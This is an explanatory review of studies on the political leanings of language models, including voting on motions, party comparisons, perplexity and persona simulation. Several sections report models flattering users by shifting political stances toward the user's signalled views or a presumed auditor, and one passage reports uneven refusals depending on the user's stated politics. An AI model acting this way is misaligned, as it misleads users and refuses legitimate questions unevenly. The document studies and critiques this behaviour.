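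The experts have not scored any language models, so the researchers worked out a formula from the parties, whose votes and scores are both known:

predicted score = a + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each v is a vote on one motion, 1 for and −1 against, and each w is the weight of that motion. On the economic scale, a vote for a motion backed mainly by right-wing parties tends to raise the score. With 15 Dutch parties and 2,701 motions, countless sets of weights would fit the parties perfectly, so the researchers used partial least squares, a method that condenses the votes into a few patterns that vary together with the experts' scores. When they left out one party at a time and predicted its scores from the others, the predictions accounted for 81 to 97 per cent of the variation. They then put the models' votes into the same formula.

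In Norway, the models were near Labour and the parties to its left. In Spain, they were between the moderate left and the centre, closest to the Socialists (PSOE) and two Catalan nationalist parties, ERC and Junts, and far from the People's Party and Vox. In the Netherlands, the models scored about 4 to 6 on economics, which Chen and colleagues describe as the range of the progressive and centre-left parties. On the cultural scale they scored 5 to 6, near the Christian Democrats (CDA), while GroenLinks-PvdA, the Party for the Animals and two other progressive parties scored 1 to 2. These cultural scores do not fit the paper's overall description of the models as culturally progressive, and they are hard to reconcile with the models' high agreement with some of those progressive parties.

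The two measures can differ because parties vote along their own lines much more consistently than models do. A model that sided with the progressives on two thirds of the motions might agree with them more than with anyone else, yet its other votes would move its score towards the middle. A model that voted at random would probably also end up near the middle. Leaving out one party at a time cannot reveal this problem, because every party in the test votes consistently. The map is therefore weak evidence that the models are moderate, and the agreement figures are a better guide to which way they lean.

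### Rewording the instruction and naming a party

To test whether wording affected the models' votes, Chen and colleagues rephrased the voting instruction for the Dutch and Norwegian motions. They added detail, reversed the order of the options, or replaced "for" and "against" with pairs such as "support" and "oppose". Mistral 7B, Falcon3 7B and Llama 2 7B changed their votes most often. GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 rarely did, although GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on the Political Compass Test.

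The ranking of parties hardly moved, even for the models that changed many individual votes. A simple example shows why. If a model agrees with one party on 70 per cent of motions and with another on 40 per cent, and a new wording reverses a random tenth of its votes, agreement with the first party falls to 66 per cent, because the model loses a tenth of its matches and gains a tenth of its mismatches. Agreement with the second rises to 42 per cent. The gap narrows from 30 points to 24, but the order stays the same. A wording that shifted most of the changed votes in one direction could affect the ranking more.

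Naming the party behind a motion had a more political effect. The researchers repeated every motion with the name of each party in turn and calculated

entity bias = % of motions supported with the party's name − % supported with no name

If a model supports 60 per cent of motions when no party is named and 50 per cent when the same motions are attributed to Vox, its entity bias towards Vox is −10. Most models supported motions less when they were attributed to a right-wing party, and the drop was large for GPT-4o mini in all three countries. The text of the motions stayed the same, so their content cannot explain the drop. Positive biases were smaller and less consistent. Llama 2 7B supported Spanish motions more whichever party was named, while the Norwegian model's support rose for motions attributed to the Socialist Left but fell for those attributed to the far-left Red Party or the Conservatives.

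### Candidate tests and referendums

Newer models also come out at or left of the centre of Danish politics. In February and March 2026, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues tested several leading models, including ones from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on statements from tests that match Danish voters with candidates. They mapped the statements on an economic axis and a libertarian–authoritarian one. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*, the models clustered near the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party.

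*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) suggests that which party models resemble depends on what they are asked to decide. Barmettler gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application, and compared their answers with those of 184 Swiss members of parliament. Agreement was generally highest with the Social Democrats and Greens and lowest with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. Barmettler then had eight leading models vote on 48 real referendums, using the government's short summary of each proposal. These eight had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with The Centre, a centrist party, on Smartvote, but on the referendums they agreed with The Centre 22 points more than with the Social Democrats.

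Barmettler concludes that models are progressive about abstract questions and centrist about concrete decisions, but the experiment doesn't quite isolate that difference. The Smartvote prompts included arguments for and against each policy, which the referendum summaries did not, and Smartvote offered four answers where the referendums offered two. The referendums took place between March 2021 and March 2026, so the results were probably in some models' training data and may have influenced their answers. GPT-5.4 matched the outcome of 47 of the 48 referendums, and a model that repeats outcomes will agree with whichever parties usually win.

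Two of the eight models, Grok and Mistral, voted no almost regardless of the proposal. Grok supported 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral supported 8. Grok rejected progressive and conservative proposals at nearly the same rate (91 and 94 per cent). When a model votes this way, its agreement with a party mostly reflects how often that party recommended voting no.

### Recommending a party

A model also doesn't necessarily recommend the party it votes like. In their second experiment, the Danish researchers created fictitious voters from real candidates' answers and asked chatbots which party each voter should choose. The recommendations don't fit a simple preference for the left, because the chatbots named the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some chatbots never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats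 first.

The Dutch data protection authority found something similar before the October 2025 election. Digital Watch's *Dutch watchdog warns AI chatbots threaten election integrity* reports that in more than half of the authority's tests, chatbots suggested either GroenLinks-PvdA or the PVV. They rarely suggested the CDA, even when the user's answers closely matched its programme. Yet the PVV was one of the two parties whose votes least resembled those of the models Chen and colleagues tested. The chatbots may have suggested the best-known party on the left and on the right.

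Miyazaki and Hall tested chatbots during Japan's February 2026 election to find out whether biases documented in the United States carry over to other countries. According to Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, left-leaning policy stances led five models to recommend the Japanese Communist Party because of the sources the models could access.

### The middle of Swedish politics

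Before the Swedish election of September 2026, Bruinsma and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind to use writing tasks. They took 97 issues and the eight parliamentary parties' positions on them from three voting advice applications, then added ten issues of their own. They combined these 107 issues with 77 *IssueBench* templates in Swedish, such as requests for a speech or a social media caption, and kept the neutral, positive and negative versions of each prompt. Six models wrote about 148,000 texts in response.

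Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that Grok was the exception. According to Bruinsma, the models cannot be said to support any party and often end up near the middle.

For the comparison with parties, the researchers used only the neutral prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each text on the five-point *IssueBench* scale, which they converted to scores from −2 (wholly against the proposal) to 2 (wholly in favour). A model's score on an issue is the average for its texts. Each party's position is −2, −1, 1 or 2, and

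distance = average over the 97 issues of | model's score − party's position |

The table gives the distances for five of the eight parties, from left to right.

| Model | Left Party | Social Democrats | Centre Party | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.54 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.58 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.54 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
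| Mistral Large | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.54 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| GPT | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.66 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, sometimes by less than a hundredth of a point. After correction for multiple comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another.

Neutral texts help to explain why the distances are so similar. They count as 0, as in *IssueBench*, but no party can have that position here. A model that wrote only neutral texts would be 1 away from every mild party position and 2 away from every firm one, so its distance from a party would depend on how firmly the party answered but not on which side it took. GPT wrote mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 issues, and its distances from all eight parties lie between 1.52 and 1.78. The Social Democrats' small lead may therefore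 be partly due to how often the applications recorded them as mildly for or against.

A tendency to argue for whatever the prompt proposes could also place a model in the middle. Under the neutral prompts, no model wrote mostly unfavourable texts on any issue. The wording may have encouraged this, since the study's example of a neutral prompt is a request for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro". The list contains proposals from both left and right, so a model that favoured all of them would agree with each side on some and seem to belong to neither. The five models other than Grok averaged 0.83 in favour of introducing a third legal gender and 0.79 in favour of repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although these proposals are politically opposed.

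Grok is a clearer case. It took the conservative side on both issues, opposing the third legal gender (−0.46) and strongly favouring repeal (1.92). It also favoured requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants (1.22, against an average of −0.03 for the other models). It was more supportive of deportation and harsher sentences too, but this is weaker evidence because Grok was generally readier than the others to write wholly favourable texts. Grok stands out for its stances on particular issues, but its distances to the parties still place it in the middle, equally close to the Social Democrats and to the Moderates, the party of the prime minister at the time.

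### Why the centre moves from country to country

The same answers can be left-wing in one country and centrist in another. On a hypothetical scale of economic policy from 0 (left) to 10 (right), two American parties might score 4 and 8, while eight Swedish parties might be spread from 1 to 7. A model that scored 4 would match the more left-wing American party but would be in the middle of the Swedish parties.

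The questions used to compare models with parties also differ between countries. An American test may include a question on whether the government should guarantee health insurance, which divides Democrats from Republicans. Sweden already has tax-funded healthcare, and the Swedish questions instead include one on whether the central government should take over running it. Support for public healthcare would move a model's score to the left in the American test but hardly affect its result in the Swedish one. Bruinsma and colleagues point to Sweden's higher taxes and more extensive welfare services to explain why their results differ from those of *IssueBench*. They add that the Social Democrats, though slightly to the left on economics, have moved right on crime and defence. A model's closeness to the party therefore has to be interpreted separately for each subject.

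But models can still come out on the left when they are compared with many parties. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) compared three models with the parties in Germany's 2025 election and found average agreement of 79.3 per cent with the Greens and 76.1 per cent with the Left Party. Models were also on the left in the comparison with votes in Norway, which has a multi-party system too. The Swedish study used different models and tasks and allowed neutral answers, so its centrist result may owe as much to its method as to Swedish politics.

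### Predicting what parties write

Votes reveal nothing about how well a model handles a party's language. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* measures this with perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. For a text of L tokens to which the model assigns probability P,

perplexity = 2^(−(log₂ P) / L)

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. Computing perplexity requires no questions or answers, so it works on base models too. The study applied it and related measures to manifestos, parliamentary debates and European Parliament speeches in 37 languages, using five base models and their post-trained versions.

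One comparison ranked five families of parties, in each of ten languages, by how predictable their manifestos were to a language model. Last place earned 0 points and first place 4, so each family would average 2 points if the model predicted all of their manifestos equally well.

| Party family | Range of average scores across the ten models |
|---|---|
| Socialist and other left | 1.5–2.2 |
| Social democratic | 3.0–3.3 |
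| Liberal | 1.5–2.0 |
| Conservative | 2.4–3.1 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4–0.8 |

The order does not run strictly from left to right, because conservative texts were easier to predict than liberal or socialist ones. The European Parliament speeches did not follow a left-right order either. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest base model, had a perplexity of 17.7 on speeches from the centre-left group and 17.8 on those from the centre-right group, the two biggest groups. Its perplexity was 17.9 for a Eurosceptic right-wing group and 21.0 for the Greens.

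A model can predict a speech well and still generate arguments against it, so low perplexity is not a sign of agreement. It may reflect how much a party publishes or how conventional its style is. Parties whose speeches had higher perplexity tended to get worse machine translations from the same models. Across the eight European groups, the correlation between perplexity and translation quality ranged from −0.26 to −0.88, depending on the model and the measure of quality. A model can therefore translate some politicians less accurately even if it never expresses a stance on what they say.

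### Reacting to politicians' posts

Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, used politicians' posts on the social media platform X, which are less formal than motions and manifestos. They chose 100 posts from the ruling bloc and 100 from the opposition in each of 23 countries, for a total of 4,600 posts by about 200 politicians, and translated those not in English. Each model answered five multiple-choice questions about a post, wrote a reply to the politician, and wrote a comment for sharing the post. Another model, Gemma 3 27B, classified the replies and comments. Human checkers accepted its label for 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 comments.

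Asking models whether they support or oppose posts from political blocs tests how they react to slogans, accusations and current events, which seldom appear in voting records. It also replaces left and right with government and opposition, which exist even where the usual ideological labels fit badly. The published results cover five countries. Most of the nine models supported posts by American Democrats more than those by Republicans, and most opposed posts from Russia's ruling bloc more often than they supported them. All nine supported posts from both blocs in Ukraine. DictaLM, an Israeli model, never opposed any bloc, which looks more like a general tendency to agree than a political position.

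A model can reject a post without rejecting its policy. In American posts, GPT-5.6 Luna opposed partisan accusations and the scapegoating of immigrants, among other things. A politician who attacks opponents more often may therefore draw more opposition than another with the same programme.

Osman and colleagues counted a stance only if a model's answers to different prompts broadly agreed, and often they did not. In a separate check of 2,000 posts, Gemma 3 12B took the same stance in its multiple-choice answers, reply and comment on only 714. The percentages for each bloc therefore cover only the posts on which a model's stance was stable. GPT-5.6 Luna consistently supported 4 of the 100 posts from Russia's ruling bloc and consistently opposed 17. For the Russian opposition, the figures were 42 and 2. The difference between the blocs is large, but the model had no stable stance on most of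 the ruling bloc's posts.

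## How a user's wording and identity change the answer

An unstable answer can move in any direction. In Röttger and colleagues' Political Compass experiment, the same phrase moved one model towards the centre and another further left. Loaded wording, or a remark about the user's own politics, might instead move every model towards the user's position. *Framing the Narrative* uses the term "ideological mimicry" for a shift in a model's stance towards the political position that the user's wording or identity signals. A closely related term, "political sycophancy", means agreeing with the political views that a user states or seems to hold.

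Random variation in a model's answers largely averages out over many users, but mimicry does not, because the model consistently gives liberals and conservatives different answers. A researcher who always uses the same neutral prompt will never see this difference.

The idea of sycophancy in language models goes back to *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), in which Ethan Perez and colleagues tested models with questions that language models had written. According to *Framing the Narrative*, they found that models often agreed with the answer a user preferred, and that training on human feedback could make this worse. Post-training is a plausible cause, because people who rate answers tend to like agreement, but it is probably not the only one. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) found that in most of the model families it measured,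 sycophancy was present before post-training, and later stages increased or reduced it.

### The POLI-SHIFT experiment

Olivia Macmillan-Scott and three colleagues built POLI-SHIFT, the dataset behind *Framing the Narrative*, to compare several kinds of political signal in one experiment. It covers ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, including immigration, abortion, gun control and the wars in Gaza and Ukraine. Some topics apply in only one or two of the countries, so the dataset has 23 combinations of topic and country. The researchers tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and three closed ones: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

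Their baseline questions came from the three countries' national election surveys, which avoid partisan language. They then tested three variations. The first swapped in terms that opposing sides use for the same thing, the second built a political assumption into the question, and the third put a short biography of the user before the unchanged survey question.

All answers went on a five-point scale, on which higher numbers favour what the study calls the pro-side of an issue, such as the side friendlier to immigration. For terms and premises, the models answered once in multiple-choice form and once in free text of up to 50 words. Three of the seven open-weight models also scored the free text, without knowing which model had written it, and the median of their scores correlated at 0.85 with the median of three human annotators' scores on a sample of 200 answers. The measure of mimicry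 is

effect = average stance with pro-side prompts − average stance with anti-side prompts

A model that ignored the signal, or changed its answers at random, would have an effect of about 0. The effect averaged 0.74 points for contested terms and 1.14 points for loaded premises across the ten models and both answer formats. The table gives the effects for five of the models. The last column is the difference between answers to users who called themselves liberal and those who called themselves conservative.

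| Model | Terms, multiple choice | Terms, free text | Premises, multiple choice | Premises, free text | Liberal minus conservative user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 1.19 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 1.81 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.55 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 1.69 | 1.15 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.51 | 0.27 | 1.26 | 1.02 | 1.48 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 1.18 | 0.61 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

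A model's tendency to mimic the user is quite separate from its random instability. Command A gave practically the same score each time over five repeats of the same multiple-choice terminology prompt, yet changing the terms moved its score by 1.19 points. Qwen gave contradictory answers on 10.9 per cent of the repeated prompts, but changing the terms moved its score by only 0.51 points. Repeating a prompt is therefore a poor way to predict how a model will respond to a user who phrases things differently.

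### "Undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants"

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether people who entered the country without permission should be able to apply for legal status, calling them "undocumented migrants" in one version and "illegal immigrants" in the other. If the model's answers score 4 with the first term and 3 with the second, they differ by one point, and each is closer to the side that uses that term. If they score 4 and 2, the model's answer favours the policy with the first term and opposes it with the second, which the study counts as a reversal.

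The open-weight models reversed sides in 16.9 per cent of matched pairs and the closed models in 4.2 per cent, but the closed models varied widely. GPT-6 Luna reversed in 20.9 per cent of multiple-choice pairs, close to the open-weight average of 24.0 per cent, while Claude Haiku and Gemini reversed in at most 0.9 per cent. Whether a model is open or closed therefore does not reliably predict how easily a change in terms will sway it.

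The direction of the reversals is the best evidence that they are not random. In free text, 7.2 per cent of pairs across all ten models reversed in the direction expected from the terms, and 0.3 per cent reversed in the opposite direction. Random changes would produce about as many of each. The exact rate is less certain. For the open-weight models, it ranged from 7.8 to 20.5 per cent, depending on which of the three judging models did the scoring. Reversals in the opposite direction did not exceed 1 per cent under any judge.

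The choice of terms mattered least on immigration, even though immigration is the usual example of contested language. The average effect there was 0.28 points, compared with 1.10 for Gaza and 1.01 for gun control.

Contested terms are seldom exact synonyms, so some of this movement may be reasonable. One pair of prompts asks whether the UK should give military assistance to "the Ukrainian government" in response to "Russia's unprovoked invasion", or to "the Kiev regime" in response to "Russia's special military operation". The word "unprovoked" is an argument for helping Ukraine, so a model that accepts the user's description of events has more reason to support assistance in the first version.

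### Why loaded premises are harder to interpret

The premise prompts are not matched pairs. On immigration to the United States, one multiple-choice statement is that immigrants contribute more in taxes than they receive in public benefits, and an opposing one is that immigration depresses wages and takes jobs from American workers. These are separate factual claims, and someone could consistently accept both. But the study reverses the scores for anti-side statements, so a model that answers "agree" to both gets 4 for the first and 2 for the second, and appears to have moved two points even though its opinion has not changed.

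Before reverse-scoring, the open-weight models' average agreement was 4.29 for pro-side statements and 2.47 for anti-side ones. Reversing the second score gives 3.53, and the difference of 0.76 is the measured effect. The models therefore generally favoured the pro side in both sets of statements, but agreed with pro-side statements more strongly than they disagreed with anti-side ones. A model with one fixed view and a mild tendency to agree could produce the same pattern. In about a fifth of the topic-country combinations, the open-weight models on average agreed with both sets of statements, and these cases accounted for 38 per cent of the effect.

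In free text, the same premises become questions, such as "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" A model that explains how has answered the question, and the judges will probably score its explanation as opposed to immigration. Challenging the premise would often be better, but failing to do so is not quite the same as changing sides. Premises had a larger average effect than contested terms (1.14 points versus 0.74) only because of free text, where their effect was about 1.55 points. In multiple choice it was about 0.73, less than the 0.92 for terms. The average for terms is therefore better evidence of mimicry than the larger average for premises.

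### What models do with information about the user

The biographies varied the user's ideology, race, gender, age and education, in 2,700 combinations. Stated ideology had by far the largest effect in all eight models with enough usable answers, and the other traits mattered little. For example, Gemma 3 27B's answers to a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old differed by about 0.1 points, compared with 1.47 for a liberal and a conservative.

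A user's identity also affected whether a model would answer. Claude Haiku initially refused 25.5 per cent of questions from conservative users, 16.2 per cent from liberals and 11.9 per cent from users described as neutral. Llama 4 Scout refused conservatives more than four times as often as liberals. A study that discards refusals will miss this difference.

A user may also state an opinion without giving an identity, or the reverse. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately by varying what 13 models were told about a user before commenting on short news items. Some prompts described the user's political type, taken from a Pew classification, and others gave a first-person opinion that revealed no identity. Judges rated the comments from −10 (left) to 10 (right), and the researchers measured the gap between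 a model's responses to right-wing and left-wing signals.

For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15.8 points for identity and −5.2 for opinion, so the model moved away from the opinions users stated. Llama 3.3 70B responded more to opinion (10.3 points) than to identity (4.6). Across the 13 models, those that responded most to identity tended to respond least to opinion. Kimi would appear fairly resistant in a sycophancy test that used only stated opinions.

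The identity effects are probably larger than they would be in ordinary use. The descriptions mentioned the group's party alignment, and the instructions told the model that it was providing an analysis for a user with this background. This wording could reasonably be read as a request to tailor the comment.

### Who models think is asking

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that the plain prompts used to measure default stances are not neutral, because models still infer who is asking. They gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Political Compass Test, a Pew quiz and 1,540 questions from the polls behind OpinionQA. They then repeated the 500 poll questions on which the parties differed most, adding the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

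Without a sentence identifying the asker, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70 to 77 per cent of the 500 questions. This fell to between 14 and 43 per cent when the asker was a conservative Republican, and all six models were then closer to Republicans overall. It rose to between 85 and 93 per cent when the asker was a progressive Democrat. Using the same kind of distance as OpinionQA, Törnberg and Schimmel calculate that the models moved eight times as far for the Republican as for the Democrat.

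The ratio of eight is large partly because models that already side with Democrats on about three quarters of questions have little room to move left. The progressive cue took up roughly half of that room. The distance measure may also miss some leftward movement, since a model that switched from a typical Democratic answer to the most progressive one would not necessarily get closer to Democrats as a group, many of whom give milder answers. In POLI-SHIFT, six of the eight models moved further for a liberal user than for a conservative one, compared with a user described as neutral, so it would be wrong to conclude that models generally adapt more to conservatives.

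Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe the likely asker behind the plain prompt, and 94 per cent of replies described a researcher, pollster or academic. For the 30 most partisan questions, they also asked which answer this person wanted to hear. The models chose the answer Democrats favour 75 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent when the asker was a progressive Democrat and 19 per cent when the asker was a conservative Republican. The researchers conclude that part of the left-wing lean in standard tests comes from models tailoring their answers to please a presumed academic.

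Models may lean left because they predict that the asker wants left-leaning answers, but the evidence also fits a simpler explanation. A model that rates the left-leaning answer as best may predict that the asker wants it too, so the lean would cause the prediction. One of the study's own checks supports this. An asker introduced as a student doing civics homework got almost the same answers as an anonymous one, and an asker introduced as an ordinary American or a retiree got answers about 0.03 further right on a scale from 0 to 1. For a conservative Republican, the shift on the same questions was 0.47. So the lean remains when the asker is not an academic, and people who don't mention their politics will probably get answers close to the default.

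The added sentence is also ambiguous. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" describes the user, but a model might respond as if told to answer like a conservative Republican, which is closer to role-play. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the effect.

### ChatGPT with its memory on and off

Few people state their party before asking a chatbot a question, but it may already have information about them. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) explains that ChatGPT's memory can draw on saved details and earlier conversations. Princeton researchers tested how this affects answers about a real election and published the results in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026).

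Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the US midterm elections, researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. The participants installed a browser extension that put political questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts. They also told the researchers about their politics, but the researchers did not pass this on to ChatGPT. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

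ChatGPT never words an answer exactly the same way twice, so a difference between one answer with memory and one without could be due to chance. For this reason the extension asked each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two language models, which did not know which answers used memory, rated all four from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to 3 (favours the Republican side). The researchers then calculated

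memory effect = average gap between answers with and without memory − average gap between answers in the same setting

Suppose the two answers with memory both score 0, and the two without score −1 and −2. The gaps between each answer with memory and each one without are 1, 2, 1 and 2, an average of 1.5. The gaps between answers in the same setting are 0 and 1, an average of 0.5. Subtracting this ordinary variation gives a memory effect of 1.0.

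The actual effect of memory on slant was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, counting shifts in either direction. When the researchers took account of each participant's party, they found that memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own side, as if about one answer in twelve had moved by a whole point. The evidence for this direction is weaker (p < 0.05) than the evidence that memory changes the slant at all (p < 0.001).

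The judges found that only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers recommended voting for a particular candidate, both with memory on. The slant seemed to come mostly from what the answers emphasised. Although the average change was small, some answers changed a lot. For example, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory and −3 with it, and the second answer recommended the Democratic candidate.

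The project published this preliminary analysis six days after the audit ended and warns that the numbers may change. The comparison may understate the total effect of personalisation, because ChatGPT can often access a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

Memory had a much smaller effect than the biographies in POLI-SHIFT. This is unsurprising because the biographies stated the user's ideology just before a contested question, whereas many people may never have told ChatGPT their politics. The Princeton researchers could not control what ChatGPT remembered, so they cannot tell which memories mattered. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) could separate the effects of different memories because it gives an AI agent a single planted memory, such as the user's party, occupation or favourite publisher. However, it does not test ordinary ChatGPT accounts. One of the planted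 memories is that the user keeps a houseplant, which should not affect any political answer.

### Helpfulness or an echo chamber

Researchers at MIT and Stanford put more than 12,000 questions about the US election to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They collected over 16 million answers, according to *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025). The questions came in 22 versions, some of which began with a phrase such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) found that every model they analysed was sensitive to these phrases to some degree. Gemini 1.0 Pro was the most sensitive overall, while GPT-4o reacted especially strongly to the user's party.

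Their measure shows that answers changed, but not whether they moved towards the user's views. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates the distance between two embeddings. An answer that became more favourable to Republicans could be as far from the original as one that discussed a different subject.

The examples show more clearly which way the answers shift. When asked about healthcare as a political issue, Claude 3.5 Sonnet told a Democrat about expanding access and mentioned that Medicare for All had gained support among progressives. It told a Republican about reducing government involvement, lowering costs and increasing consumer choice. The two answers had mostly the same content but differed in order and emphasis.

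A Republican who asks about healthcare may want to know what Republicans propose, and advice on whom to vote for would be little use if it ignored the user's priorities. Cen and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off between responding to users and staying neutral, rather than treating all sensitivity to the user as a fault.

This defence is convincing when users ask for a tailored answer or when the question depends on their values. It does not justify a model supporting a policy when the user says "undocumented" and opposing it when the user says "illegal", because neither user asked for a different conclusion. It also does not justify changing answers to questions of fact. *Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that told six models to support or challenge a user's belief with prompts that only mentioned the belief. The topics ranged from abortion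 to whether gravity makes objects fall, and the paper reports that models adapted to the framing even on factual subjects.

Users can't easily notice that an answer has been adapted to them, because each sees only one version. Fu and colleagues found that the share of comments that left out one side's facts rose from 9 to 28 per cent when a user stated an opinion, and to 20 per cent when the model had only the user's identity, even though the stance had clearly shifted in that case too. Answers that adapt to identity can therefore look more balanced than those that adapt to a stated opinion.

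We don't yet know whether this adaptation to users creates echo chambers. None of these experiments measured whether users' opinions became more extreme, and *Framing the Narrative* says its results do not show that chatbots are more one-sided than social media. Adaptation can also make an answer more balanced. Hall's raters saw a left-wing slant in most models' default answers, so a shift towards a Republican user may be a shift towards the middle. In the Princeton audit, a Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. For a Democrat, the same kind of adaptation adds to any left-wing slant already in the default answer.

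Cen told Kulp that developers could have a model start with a fairly generic answer to a political question and let the conversation shape what follows. People who want an answer suited to their values could then ask for one, and would know they had asked. This approach would do less to limit the effect of contested terms, because those are already in the question before the model first answers.

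## Asking a model to answer as a member of a group

Users can unintentionally shift a model's answers by mentioning their politics, and researchers do so deliberately by telling the model to answer as someone else. If this works, a model whose default answers resemble those of liberals could answer as conservatives would, and pollsters could replace some interviews with prompts. Researchers call the resulting answers silicon samples. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) attributes the idea behind them, "algorithmic fidelity", to Argyle and colleagues (2023).

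### Backstories from election surveys

A model has high algorithmic fidelity if the relationships between attitudes, ideas and social backgrounds in its answers match those in real groups of people. Argyle and colleagues thought that GPT-3, a base model OpenAI released in 2020, contained many slants, and that the right prompt could bring out the slant of a particular group.

They tested this with the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters. For each respondent in 2012, 2016 and 2020, they turned the person's survey answers into a short first-person backstory with details such as race, age, party, ideology and churchgoing. The prompt ended with an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for", and they recorded the probability the model assigned to each candidate's name.

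Using real people's backgrounds also corrects for the fact that internet users are not a representative sample of voters:

Republican share = sum over all backgrounds of P × P(Republican vote | background)

The survey supplies the share of voters with each background, so the model only has to estimate how likely people with that background are to vote Republican. If the model's estimate is 70 per cent for a background shared by 30 per cent of voters, and 40 per cent for the background of the rest, the overall estimate is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 49 per cent. The correction fails if the model is wrong about how people with a given background vote.

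| Republican candidate | GPT-3's estimate | Survey respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Romney, 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% |
| Trump, 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% |
| Trump, 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% |

GPT-3 also predicted individuals' votes well, and its predictions correlated with their reported votes at 0.90 to 0.94. Its training text ended in 2019, so it could not have learned the 2020 votes from news reports.

The backstories given to GPT-3 included party and ideology, and knowing that someone is a conservative Republican is usually enough to guess their vote. GPT-3 did worst on independents who leaned toward neither party, whose backstories lacked this clue. The result is good evidence that the model knew how partisans vote, but much weaker evidence that it could infer people's opinions from their age, race and religion.

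In a harder test, the researchers gave GPT-3 a person's answers to 11 questions and had it predict the twelfth. They measured how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were associated, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the simulated and human figures differed by only 0.026 on average. However, every simulated pair combined a predicted answer with a real one from the prompt. Simulated respondents might be much less realistic if GPT-3 had to generate all 12 answers.

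### Too little disagreement

Bisbee and colleagues (2024) used the 2016 and 2020 election surveys to test ChatGPT on attitudes instead of votes. They described 7,530 respondents to GPT-3.5 and had it rate social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) as each respondent would, 30 times per person. The overall averages were fairly close to the human ones, but simulated partisans were too extreme, often by 10 to 20 points. For example, simulated Democrats rated liberals higher and conservatives lower than real Democrats did.

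The simulated answers also varied too little and often had the wrong relationship to people's backgrounds. Bisbee and colleagues estimated how ratings depended on traits such as age, income and race, using both the human answers and ChatGPT's. The two estimates differed significantly in 48 per cent of cases. In about a third of those, or about 15 per cent of all cases, ChatGPT's answers gave the wrong direction for the relationship.

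Removing party and ideology from the personas sharply increased errors in ratings of politically charged groups, such as the parties, gay people and Muslims. Removing the demographic details instead made almost no difference. This supports the suspicion that political labels also accounted for most of the accuracy in the voting experiment.

Results also depended on the date. The researchers ran the same prompt in April, June and July 2023. OpenAI updated the model in late June, and the July ratings were noticeably closer to the middle, especially where the April ones had been very cold. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four of the other choices researchers have to make: the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and the way of sampling answers from a scale. Someone who tries many combinations and reports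 the one that best matches a known survey will make the method look more reliable than it is.

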